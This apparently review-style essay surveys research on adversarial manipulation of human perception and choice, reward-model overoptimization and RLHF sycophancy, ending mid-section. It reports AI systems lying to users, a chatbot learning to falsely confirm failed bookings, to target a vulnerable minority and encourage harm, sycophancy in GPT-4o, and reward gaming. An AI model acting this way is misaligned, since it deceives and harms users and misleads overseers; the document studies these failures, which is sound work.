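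*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* reports that some networks whose own pictures fail to drive neurons can still predict which pictures from other networks will do so. Developers would miss this ability if they tested a model only on pictures made with that same model.

### The better model has blind spots too

Adversarially trained networks also make large errors in predicting how people categorize images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures on which two of four of the best such networks confidently disagreed, such as one labeled "lion" by one network and "race car" by the other. They used a program that generates realistic images, so the pictures contained object-like shapes and not just noise. Sixty people judged 1,008 pictures, and ten people chose between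 the two labels for each one.

People mostly agreed with each other, so the majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice 85 to 87% of the time. Each of the four networks predicted people's choices correctly 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to test it, no better than chance. The two networks in a pair always disagreed, so their scores had to average 50%. But a network that matched human judgement would have scored about 86%, and its rivals would have done worse.

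The networks looked better on pictures that nobody had designed against them. Reznik and colleagues tried 17 other adversarially trained networks, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that scored higher on the usual robustness tests did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable only near natural photographs, and does little to set the boundaries between categories farther away.

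Suppose a developer wants to certify that no change within some budget will alter what people see. The developer might prove that a network M gives the original category a probability of at least 0.9 for every such change. If M and people never differ by more than e on any of these pictures, it follows that

H(original category | x + δ) ≥ 0.9 − e, whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Without a value for e, the proof applies only to the network. The certificate depends on the network's worst-case accuracy, but experiments measure the difference between the network and people only on the pictures they include. People were less sensitive than the network in the 2023 experiment, which is encouraging because the network tended to overestimate the danger. But that result was an average, and people may be more sensitive than the network on some pictures.

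Further work on monkeys suggests that more data alone may not make e small. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) fitted an adversarially trained network to about ten recording sites at a time in three macaques. They then made nearly imperceptible changes to new photographs to try to raise activity in a chosen pattern across the sites. Activity moved in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of its normal variation, 2.6 times as much as it moved in unintended ways. One site that normally fired 54 to 294 times a second rose to an average of 514.

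The network had predicted larger effects and fewer unintended ones. To investigate the gap, the team replaced the monkey with artificial neurons taken from the network. Even with a training set as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, control was five times less precise than predicted. The experiments did not test whether the monkeys saw or did anything differently.

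People also differ, so a model of the average viewer leaves out things that a personal model could exploit. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated ambiguous handwritten digits and collected 116,715 judgements of them from 246 people. They then tuned networks to 18 new volunteers, using about 500 answers from each, and generated digits intended to look like one number to one member of a pair and a different number to the other. The share of digits on which the pair split between those two numbers was about 3 percentage points higher than in the original set, and the share of those splits that went in the intended direction was about 12 points higher. These gains are modest, but a service could easily collect 500 answers from someone who uses it every day.

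### From pictures to beliefs

None of these experiments produced a lasting change in belief. Participants labelled or compared pictures that had no bearing on their lives, and they had no reason to question what they saw. Both Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the face look more trustworthy, though Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether this would work.

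Words are also harder to search than pixels. A program can change an image's 150,528 numbers by tiny amounts and calculate the effect of each change, but text has no equally natural measure of a small change, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. In a long conversation, the person can ask questions, check facts and think again the next day. The system can also adapt to the person's replies, whereas a picture is fixed. We therefore can't use the 90% disruption rate to estimate how many people a chatbot could persuade.

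The argument about failed attacks does apply to persuasion, because it depends on how well someone has searched, not on anything specific to vision. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion found a small average effect, which is good evidence about the method its chatbot used but much weaker evidence about methods that a search guided by a better model of people might find.

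## An adversary trained on a model of human choice

A program that learns by trial and error to steer people may need hundreds of thousands of attempts, far more than volunteers could sit through. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) therefore trained the program on a model of human choice in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

Dezfouli and colleagues began by fitting a recurrent neural network to people's choices in ordinary versions of a task. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. After each choice, it updates the summary and gives a probability for every possible next choice. Training raises the probabilities it gives to the choices people actually made. The networks were tiny, with between three and ten internal units depending on the task.

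They then froze the network and trained a second program, the adversary, to control it. The adversary chose what the network would see or win next, and was rewarded whenever the network behaved as the experimenters wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network still tracked each person's history, and the adversary received the network's summary before every move.

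### Three games

The first task came from a competition to find out who could bias people's choices most, which Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. In each of 100 trials, a person picks one of two squares and wins a cent if that square carries a reward. The person never learns whether the other square carried one. The adversary places the rewards to try to make the person favour one square, the target, but it must put exactly 25 rewards on each square.

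Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These 157 people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. In simulation, the network chose the target 76.4% of the time.

In the simulations, the adversary rewarded the target heavily at first, then only occasionally, which was enough to keep the network choosing it. It placed the other square's rewards at moments when the network was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated players tried the other square once, won nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary then put a reward on the square they had just left.

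The adversary learned these tactics in training, and they don't depend on a weakness peculiar to humans. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimate of each option's value after every reward, and the algorithm chose the target 73.4% of the time. Any learner that treats rewards as independent of its own habits will underrate a square whose rewards it keeps missing.

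The second task tested self-control. People saw 350 symbols and had to press a key for the common kind and hold back for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of them. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and had no access to people's responses. People made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random order. The adversary put more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people make errors more often, but still spread them out, since a cluster would have kept people alert. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, which may have removed some of the people the adversary affected most.

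In the third task, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to repay. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to the choices of 232 people who had received random repayments, then used it to train two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make both players' total earnings equal.

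The first adversary repaid generously in the early rounds, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and paid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than random repayments did. The second had a harder problem than it seems. If the person invests i units, they keep 20 − i and the adversary holds 3i, so equal earnings require a repayment of

r = 2i − 10

This is negative when i is below 5, so no repayment can make the round fair. The second adversary therefore also began with generous repayments, to raise investments enough that it could balance the totals. It left a significantly smaller gap between the players' totals than random repayments or the first adversary did.

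### What the adversary had learned

An adversary might succeed by finding tactics that work on any learner, or by exploiting details of the one it was trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues tested which by swapping the opponents in the first task. The table gives the percentage of target choices.

| Adversary trained against | Facing the network fitted to Q-learning | Facing the network fitted to people | Facing real people |
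|---|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to Q-learning | 73.8 | 58.1 | not tested |
| Network fitted to people | 55.2 | 76.4 | 70 |

The adversary trained for people lost almost four fifths of its advantage over the 50% baseline against a Q-learner, and the adversary trained for Q-learning lost about two thirds of its advantage against the network fitted to people. So most of what each had learned was specific to its own opponent. The adversary trained for people kept about three quarters of its advantage against real people, so a network with ten units had captured much of what mattered for this attack.

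These swaps were simulations, and nobody tried the Q-learning adversary on volunteers. The results agree with the experience of vision researchers, whose image changes hardly affected people until the researchers used a better model to design them.

### Histories that nobody had lived through

The network was fitted to data from people playing for ordinary rewards. An adversary creates unusual sequences of wins and losses, so the network may face histories unlike any in that data, where its predictions are little more than guesses. Dezfouli and colleagues call this extrapolation error, and they kept their networks small partly to limit it.

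The danger grows with the number of options the adversary compares. Suppose 1,000 reward schedules would all make people choose the target 60% of the time, and the model's predictions for them are typically off by 4 percentage points in random directions. The schedule with the highest prediction will then have a predicted rate of about 73% but an actual rate of 60%. The fall from 76.4% to 70% in the first task could have a similar cause, although Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the volunteers in the test may also have differed from those whose data were used to fit the model.

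They suggest that experimenters whose first attempt fails add the new results to the data, refit the network, retrain the adversary and repeat. They conjecture that this process will often converge. A company with many users could run the same loop, and its data would come to include the situations that its system tends to create. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) says that nobody has yet tested whether the larger behavioural models built since extrapolate reliably to conditions with more extreme outcomes than those in their training data.

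### One success, or no failures

Let g(a) be the share of target choices that people make under a reward rule a. An attacker who wants a share of at least t needs one rule that works:

∃a: g(a) ≥ t

Someone who wants to guarantee that people are safe from this has to cover all of them:

∀a: g(a) < t

As with the altered pictures, the guarantor needs a limit on the model's worst error. If the model's highest prediction for any rule is m, and people never exceed its predictions by more than e, the guarantee holds whenever m + e < t.

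In the first task, the attacker's model was wrong by 6.4 points, and people still chose the target 20 points more often than chance. A guarantor using the same network to certify that no rule can push the average to 80% would need e to be below 3.6 points for every rule. This assumes that 76.4% was the network's maximum, which the adversary's training does not establish. Dan and Loewenstein count about 6 × 10^46 ways of fixing the rewards in advance, and there are many more rules that react to the person's choices. The experiment compared the network with people under only one rule.

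A model's mistakes also affect the attacker and the guarantor differently. If the model underestimates how dangerous a rule is, the attacker misses an opportunity, but the guarantor certifies a rule that will harm people. If it overestimates the danger of a harmless rule, the attacker wastes an attempt and the guarantor forbids the rule needlessly. The attacker can recover from either mistake by trying again. If each attempt independently has a one in twenty chance of working, sixty attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

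The asymmetry has limits, because the guarantor chooses what to promise. A promise that the average will stay below 95% would hold with an e of up to 18.6 points, but it would be much less useful.

### A wrong model can ruin an attack

The accuracy of an attacker's model still matters. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a schedule designed with the correct model made a Q-learner choose the target 64% of the time. A schedule designed with the wrong model achieved 53%, less than the 55% achieved by a simple rule that used no model and put the target's rewards first and the other option's last.

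Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) found something similar with real people in *Learning to Lie*. Teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After seeing everyone's answers, the students divided influence points among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. The assistant was honest for ten rounds, giving the correct answer 75% of the time. In the other fifteen, it tried to lower the team's score, and when it lied, it supported the wrong answer given by the team's most accurate member.

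Each lie costs the assistant some trust, so it has to decide which ones are worth telling. One version planned with a psychological formula in which the average trust after n_s right answers and n_f wrong ones is

(1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f)

before rescaling, where w_s and w_f measure how strongly people react to successes and failures. If both are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust of 0.75, and one more wrong answer lowers it to 0.69. The other version planned with a neural network fitted to earlier teams.

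The neural network predicted the students' allocations better than the formula did, and its attack significantly lowered the teams' scores. The formula's predictions were less accurate than assuming equal influence for everyone, and the effect of its attack was not statistically significant. Each group had only 12 or 13 teams, and the two versions also differed in their exact objectives and how far ahead they planned, so better prediction may not explain the whole difference in results. Musaffar and colleagues think their attack would be largely ineffective outside the laboratory because it needs immediate and accurate feedback about who was right.

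The students learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done most of the damage. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who work with AI, argues that such attacks can limit themselves, because people who notice a few conspicuous errors stop relying on the system and it can no longer influence them. This weakens the calculation for sixty attempts when they all target one person, but it matters less when a service can make each attempt on a different user.

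### Explanations that change the decision

In the games, the adversary controlled every reward, and few real systems have that much control. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied an attacker with much less. People used an AI recommendation to help them judge, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. An explanation beside the recommendation gave each fact, such as age or occupation, a score for how much it had counted for or against the answer. The attacker could change only these scores, and their sum still had to support the recommendation.

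Li and Yin fitted a small neural network to the decisions of 42 to 80 people for each of four tasks. It predicted 65 to 79% of individual decisions correctly, which is modest when there are only two possible answers. They then adjusted the scores, step by step, in whichever direction made the network more likely to give a biased answer, such as a high income for men and a low one for women.

In three of the four tasks, new participants who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions, as measured by the difference between groups in either false positives or false negatives. The effect in the fourth task was only marginally significant. Participants rated the altered explanations as just as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the genuine ones. This suggests they didn't notice the changes, though asking them directly about tampering would have given stronger evidence.

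A model that mispredicts a quarter or a third of all decisions was thus accurate enough for an attack, but it could not support a proof that no explanation can bias anyone.

### Attacks without a fitted model

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning entry in Dan and Loewenstein's competition, a rule the researchers wrote by hand because they suspected that people like regularity. The rule rewards every second choice of the target, later every third, then every fourth and every fifth, and breaks off the pattern whenever the person tries the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time. The success of a hand-written rule counts against the view that the fitted model is the dangerous part.

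This is practically the same as the 70% in the 2020 experiment, although the two tests used different volunteers. The handwritten rule did not need the learned model that the adversary used in place of psychological insight. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on learning from rewards may leave out the attraction of patterns. The rule itself is more worrying for a guarantor than its score, because a search confined to such a model could miss this attack.

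Chatbots can also steer people without a model fitted to them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate the options in imaginary dilemmas before and after talking to a chatbot. In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with someone, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the chatbot had a hidden goal, and in 12.8% when it did not. The difference was also large for financial decisions. Giving the chatbot a list of established manipulation tactics did not significantly increase the rate of harmful switches. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may already contain a rough model of people.

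### Who gains from a better model

Two adversaries were trained on the network from the trust game, one to take people's money and the other to share it fairly. Li and Yin also used their networks both to harm people and to help them. When they altered the explanations to steer people towards answers that were more likely to be correct, people's accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks.

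Developers of newer behavioural models acknowledge the same dual use. *OdysSim* (2026) says that the fidelity that makes a simulator of human behaviour useful for testing chatbots could also help someone generate manipulative dialogue at scale. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) warns that inferring people's dispositions could enable targeted manipulation. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) argues that a highly accurate model of someone's vulnerabilities may be more dangerous than a poor one when the model's owner has a reason to manipulate that person.

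Defenders can use such models to find and block attacks. Musaffar and colleagues suggest using theirs to identify the biases that lead people to misplace their trust. But a moderate improvement in a model probably helps an attacker sooner than it helps someone seeking a guarantee. The attacker benefits as soon as the model better predicts responses to one promising attack, while the guarantor has no proof until the error is small everywhere. A complete model would reduce the guarantor's e to zero, but the guarantor would still have to search through every rule. It would also let the attacker recover the points that the 2020 adversary lost when it was used on real people instead of the network.

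Li and Yin urge companies to secure the records of how people respond to AI advice, so that others cannot use them to build such models. This would not stop the companies themselves, or anyone who can recruit a few volunteers. The network behind one of their significant results was built from 1,080 decisions, 15 from each of 72 people.

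## Training on human approval when the measure leaves something out

Companies that run chatbots routinely collect people's responses, usually to improve the product and not to manipulate anyone. Many use these responses for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare replies, developers fit a "reward model" that predicts the ratings, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that score well. The reward model is a coarse model of what people want, and training is the optimizer.

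Training on human approval can go wrong because the reward model mispredicts people's ratings, or because people give high ratings to replies that are bad for them. A complete model of the person would fix only the first problem, since it would correctly predict that the person will approve of a harmful reply.

### What happens to attributes that nobody counts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens when a score leaves out something people value. A state of the world is a list of L attributes that people value, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and each attribute has a lowest possible value bᵢ. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function. True utility U and cost C are continuous and rise whenever any attribute rises. The optimizer receives a proxy, a continuous score that counts fewer than L attributes and rises with each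 one it counts. It then moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a state, every uncounted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Suppose an uncounted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it a little would free resources without affecting the proxy, and the optimizer could use them to raise a counted attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

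This need not be bad for people, so a second theorem gives the condition under which it must be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that these two statements are equivalent:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. This means that the set includes its boundary and that no attribute can rise or fall for ever within it. The lower limits bᵢ play no part here.
- For every number u, every such proxy and every uncounted attribute k, there is a number B such that if b_k is below B, true utility ends up at u or lower once the proxy settles at its highest value.

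Optimizing an incomplete score can do unlimited damage if an attribute the score omits can fall far enough, and if big enough changes in any direction are always either undesirable or impossible with the available resources. Diminishing returns typically produce this situation.

### Pleasantness and candour

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a two-attribute example that we can apply to a chatbot. Let x be how pleasant its replies are and y how candid. True utility is x + y, and the feasible states satisfy

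2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra point of either attribute costs twice as much as the last. Users' ratings reflect only pleasantness, so the proxy is x. Candour cannot fall below 0 for now. The best feasible state has x = y = 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64. Suppose the chatbot starts at 3 for both. The optimizer might take this path:

| Stage | Pleasantness | Candour | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
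| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Candour cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Candour cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the chatbot really improves, because it has resources to spare. After that, it loses more and more candour for each point of pleasantness it gains. In the last step, it loses two points of candour to gain a quarter of a point of pleasantness.

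If candour can go below zero, which we might interpret as active deception, the losses have no fixed limit. When the minimum candour is −10, the optimizer ends at a pleasantness of 4.32 and a true utility of −5.68.

### When the theorem gives no warning

The theorem predicts harm only when attributes can fall low enough. As Neth points out, it does not show that optimizing a proxy always leaves people worse off than before. If the chatbot had started at 2 for both attributes, its true utility would have risen from 4 to 4.25, because candour could not fall below zero.

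The compactness condition can also fail. Suppose candour and pleasantness can't be negative and can total at most 5 points, and a point of candour is worth twice as much to people as a point of pleasantness. Maximizing a score that counts only candour then reduces pleasantness to zero, which is also the best state for people.

Neth also objects that the condition excludes too much. It fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet an incomplete score can still do harm in such a world. Neth proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance", which requires that some uncounted attribute is now above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. If this condition holds and the process settles, people end up worse off than they started. The chatbot that starts at 3 and 3 meets the condition, but the one that starts at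 2 and 2 does not.

Actual Balance is plausible for candour. Today's chatbots could usually be less candid than they are, and most people would not accept complete dishonesty in exchange for slightly more pleasant replies. But the result holds only in the long run, and it can't be used to predict how much training a chatbot can undergo before the harm begins.

### Counting everything but weighing it wrongly

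A score can also count every attribute but get their importance wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume that the feasible values of the attributes are bounded. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They prove that if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less, then some score that rises with every attribute will push true utility down to η or below, however the optimizer works. The converse also holds.

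In the chatbot example, suppose the score is wx + y, where w should be 1. The optimizer ends up where 2^x is w times 2^y.

| Score | Pleasantness | Candour | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights (w = 1) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Pleasantness overweighted 3 times | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| Pleasantness overweighted 19 times | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| Candour not counted, minimum of −10 | 4.32 | −10.00 | −5.68 |

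Moderate errors in the weights do little harm here. If candour cannot go below zero, pleasantness would have to be given 19 times its proper weight before the error did as much damage as leaving candour out. If candour can go down to −10, it would take about 20,000 times the proper weight, and even a small weight on candour helps a great deal. A neglected attribute is therefore worth measuring even if nobody knows exactly how much it should count.

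That advice depends on the shape of the trade-off, and in other cases small errors can do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the score gives an intermediate step a twentieth of the reward for the real goal. Reaching the goal forces the system to spend a long time in an ordinary state, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever. Similarly, a chatbot that earns a large reward for solving a problem and a small one for each reassuring message might earn the most by never solving the problem.

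Cross and colleagues also show that a score can be accurate in almost all cases and still be highest at the worst possible state. Suppose states vary continuously, and developers have checked that the score differs from true value by more than α in less than a fraction β of cases. However small α and β are, a score can pass this check by matching the true value everywhere except in a very thin spike that makes the worst state score highest. They acknowledge that such scores are unnatural, and that their proof does not establish how likely training is to produce one.

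### Correcting the score as it goes

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the optimizer from changing the uncounted attributes. If the chatbot in the example has to keep its candour at 3, it can raise its pleasantness to at most 3.58, which is a clear improvement. This remedy is difficult to apply because nobody measures the attributes that must be held constant.

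The other is for a person to revise the score at regular intervals or switch the system off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the optimizer could destroy a lot of candour for a tiny gain in pleasantness before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimizer, one that lowers an uncounted attribute only to raise a counted one. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as

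(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is how much true utility a small amount of extra resources would buy if spent on that attribute. If the score always counts the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small steps by an efficient optimizer improve true utility.

Suppose the chatbot has reached a pleasantness of 4 and a candour of 2. Resources put into candour then add four times as much utility as resources put into pleasantness, since 2⁴ is four times 2². The person should therefore switch the score to candour, and stop when both attributes reach 3.32, where their sensitivities are equal. The system must also move slowly enough for the person to react.

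With more attributes, the two remedies work better together. At each step, the score counts only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimizer holds the rest constant. This process converges to the best feasible state, given compactness, smooth functions, and the usual assumptions of concave utility and convex cost.

Neth objects that anyone who could measure the sensitivity of every attribute would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding rule is to stop optimizing whenever true utility falls, which requires knowing only whether it is rising or falling. Even this can be hard to know if the harm is delayed or hidden. If a chatbot has deceived a user, that user won't report that it has become less candid, so asking them for more ratings may not help. Some researchers instead try to model what the evaluator failed to notice, while others limit how hard the system optimizes.

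### The curve of true against predicted reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of replies. They then optimized a chatbot's replies to score well on one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

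They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved from where it started. Let d be its square root. One method, best-of-n sampling, draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The gold score for this method followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With reinforcement learning, the formula was R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and falls.

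If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the system chooses from about 1,400 replies, and falls to 1.16 when it chooses from 60,000. The small model's score keeps rising, so anyone watching only that score would think the replies were still improving. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

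Bigger reward models and more data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Overoptimization was no worse with the larger chatbot, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

Random measurement error can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the predicted score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of predicted score brings, on average,

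Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true score. If the variances are equal, half of each gain is real. The gains are smaller than they look, but the true score never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore suspect that the fall happens mainly because optimization produces replies unlike those in the training data, where the reward model no longer works. They compare this to the theorem on omitted attributes.

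The comparison is only partly convincing. One of the examples is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. That model measures length correctly but gives it the wrong value. Omitting an attribute could produce the same curve, so we can't tell from the curve which kind of error caused it. Noise with a different distribution might also produce a fall.

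Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons. If a reinforcement learning run covers a distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same, the final score is βd ln k higher than it would be without retraining. But the fresh comparisons come from the gold model, whose scores are defined as the true scores. Real evaluators may keep making the same mistakes in every round. Gao and colleagues say that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want.

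### What later experiments found

Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Penalizing long answers to correct one known error did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

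Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much additional ratings help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the improvement in true reward was roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. Because it contains a logarithm, progress is very slow. When data is the limiting factor, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would increase the improvement by only about 9%, and doubling the improvement from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. Aouad and colleagues also prove a version of this limit for a simplified model in which replies have independent, normally distributed values. Real replies resemble one another, so a better method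 might learn more from each comparison, but the formula's close fit suggests that the methods they tested did not.

The problem persists in more capable models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including several in which a system satisfied its reward without doing the intended task. Dharna, Lu and colleagues argue that models trained on internet-scale data can make such failures worse. But we can't work out how common the failures are from a collection of anecdotes.

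### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot directly on simulated users' ratings, and it learned to target the 2% of those users who were easy to exploit. The experiment had no reward model, so errors in predicting ratings did not contribute to this behavior.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then trained it towards the replies that users liked and away from those they disliked. The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations of four kinds. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

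| Conversation | What the chatbot learned to do | Why the user's rating missed the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded | The user could not see the failure |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | The user enjoyed it at first, and any harm would come later |
| Therapy-style talk | Encourage violence, theft or drug use | The user saw the encouragement and liked it |
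| Political questions | Agree with extreme views | The user saw the agreement and liked it |

The ratings for bookings and advice left out something the user could not have known when rating. Showing the user the failed booking, or asking for a rating a month later, might fix this. In the other two cases, the user rewarded a bad reply despite having seen everything relevant in it, so more information about the reply would not be enough.

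Training can single out a small minority of users because doing so can raise average approval. Suppose encouraging a harmful wish raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 0.3 to 0.9 for 2% of users, but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.1 for everyone else. Encouraging all users would cut average approval by 0.67, while encouraging only the 2% would raise it by 0.012. That gain is small, but optimization will favor it if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart, as it could in the experiment from the background information about each user. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect would disappear with an even smaller minority.

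The researchers tried two main fixes. The first was to mix ordinary safety training data into every round. This improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to get good ratings by talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination, and the filter did not recognise this as harmful.

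Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users in the therapy-style conversations were exploitable, the chatbot's scores were no different from those before training.

The simulated users remain the study's weakest point. Williams and colleagues argue only that a small minority of real people might plausibly give such ratings. The mechanism is more credible because of a study they cite by Wen and colleagues, in which training on approval taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse.

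### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case involving real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released it over 24 and 25 April. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

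The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

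OpenAI's usual tests did not stop the release:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- A small group of users tried the new model in a comparison with the old one, and appeared to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some of the testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

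OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results were good and users had reacted positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The next day OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early.

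OpenAI already knew about sycophancy as a concept. Its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). The problem in training looks more like signals being weighted wrongly than a missing attribute, since the main signal had been restraining sycophancy and the changes diluted it. The release tests, however, did not check for sycophancy. The ratings also left something out. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

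OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. The new tests should catch another model that flatters most of its users. But unless the testers know which users to imitate, they may miss a model that flatters only a few vulnerable users, as the standard tests did in the simulated experiment.

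## Modelling what an evaluator believes

The simulated users who approved of a failed booking believed that it had gone through. Real evaluators have made the same kind of mistake. In an early experiment, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting such approval to what the evaluator thought had happened. If developers know that the evaluator believed they saw a grasp, they can infer from the rating that the evaluator likes grasping, and reward real grasps from then on. This takes much less than a complete model of the person, because developers need to know what the evaluator believes about each thing they are shown, but not how the evaluator would respond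 to every possible input.

### Features, strengths and values

Lang and Forré's model of an evaluator has four parts:

- a finite list of features that the person cares about, such as whether a program works
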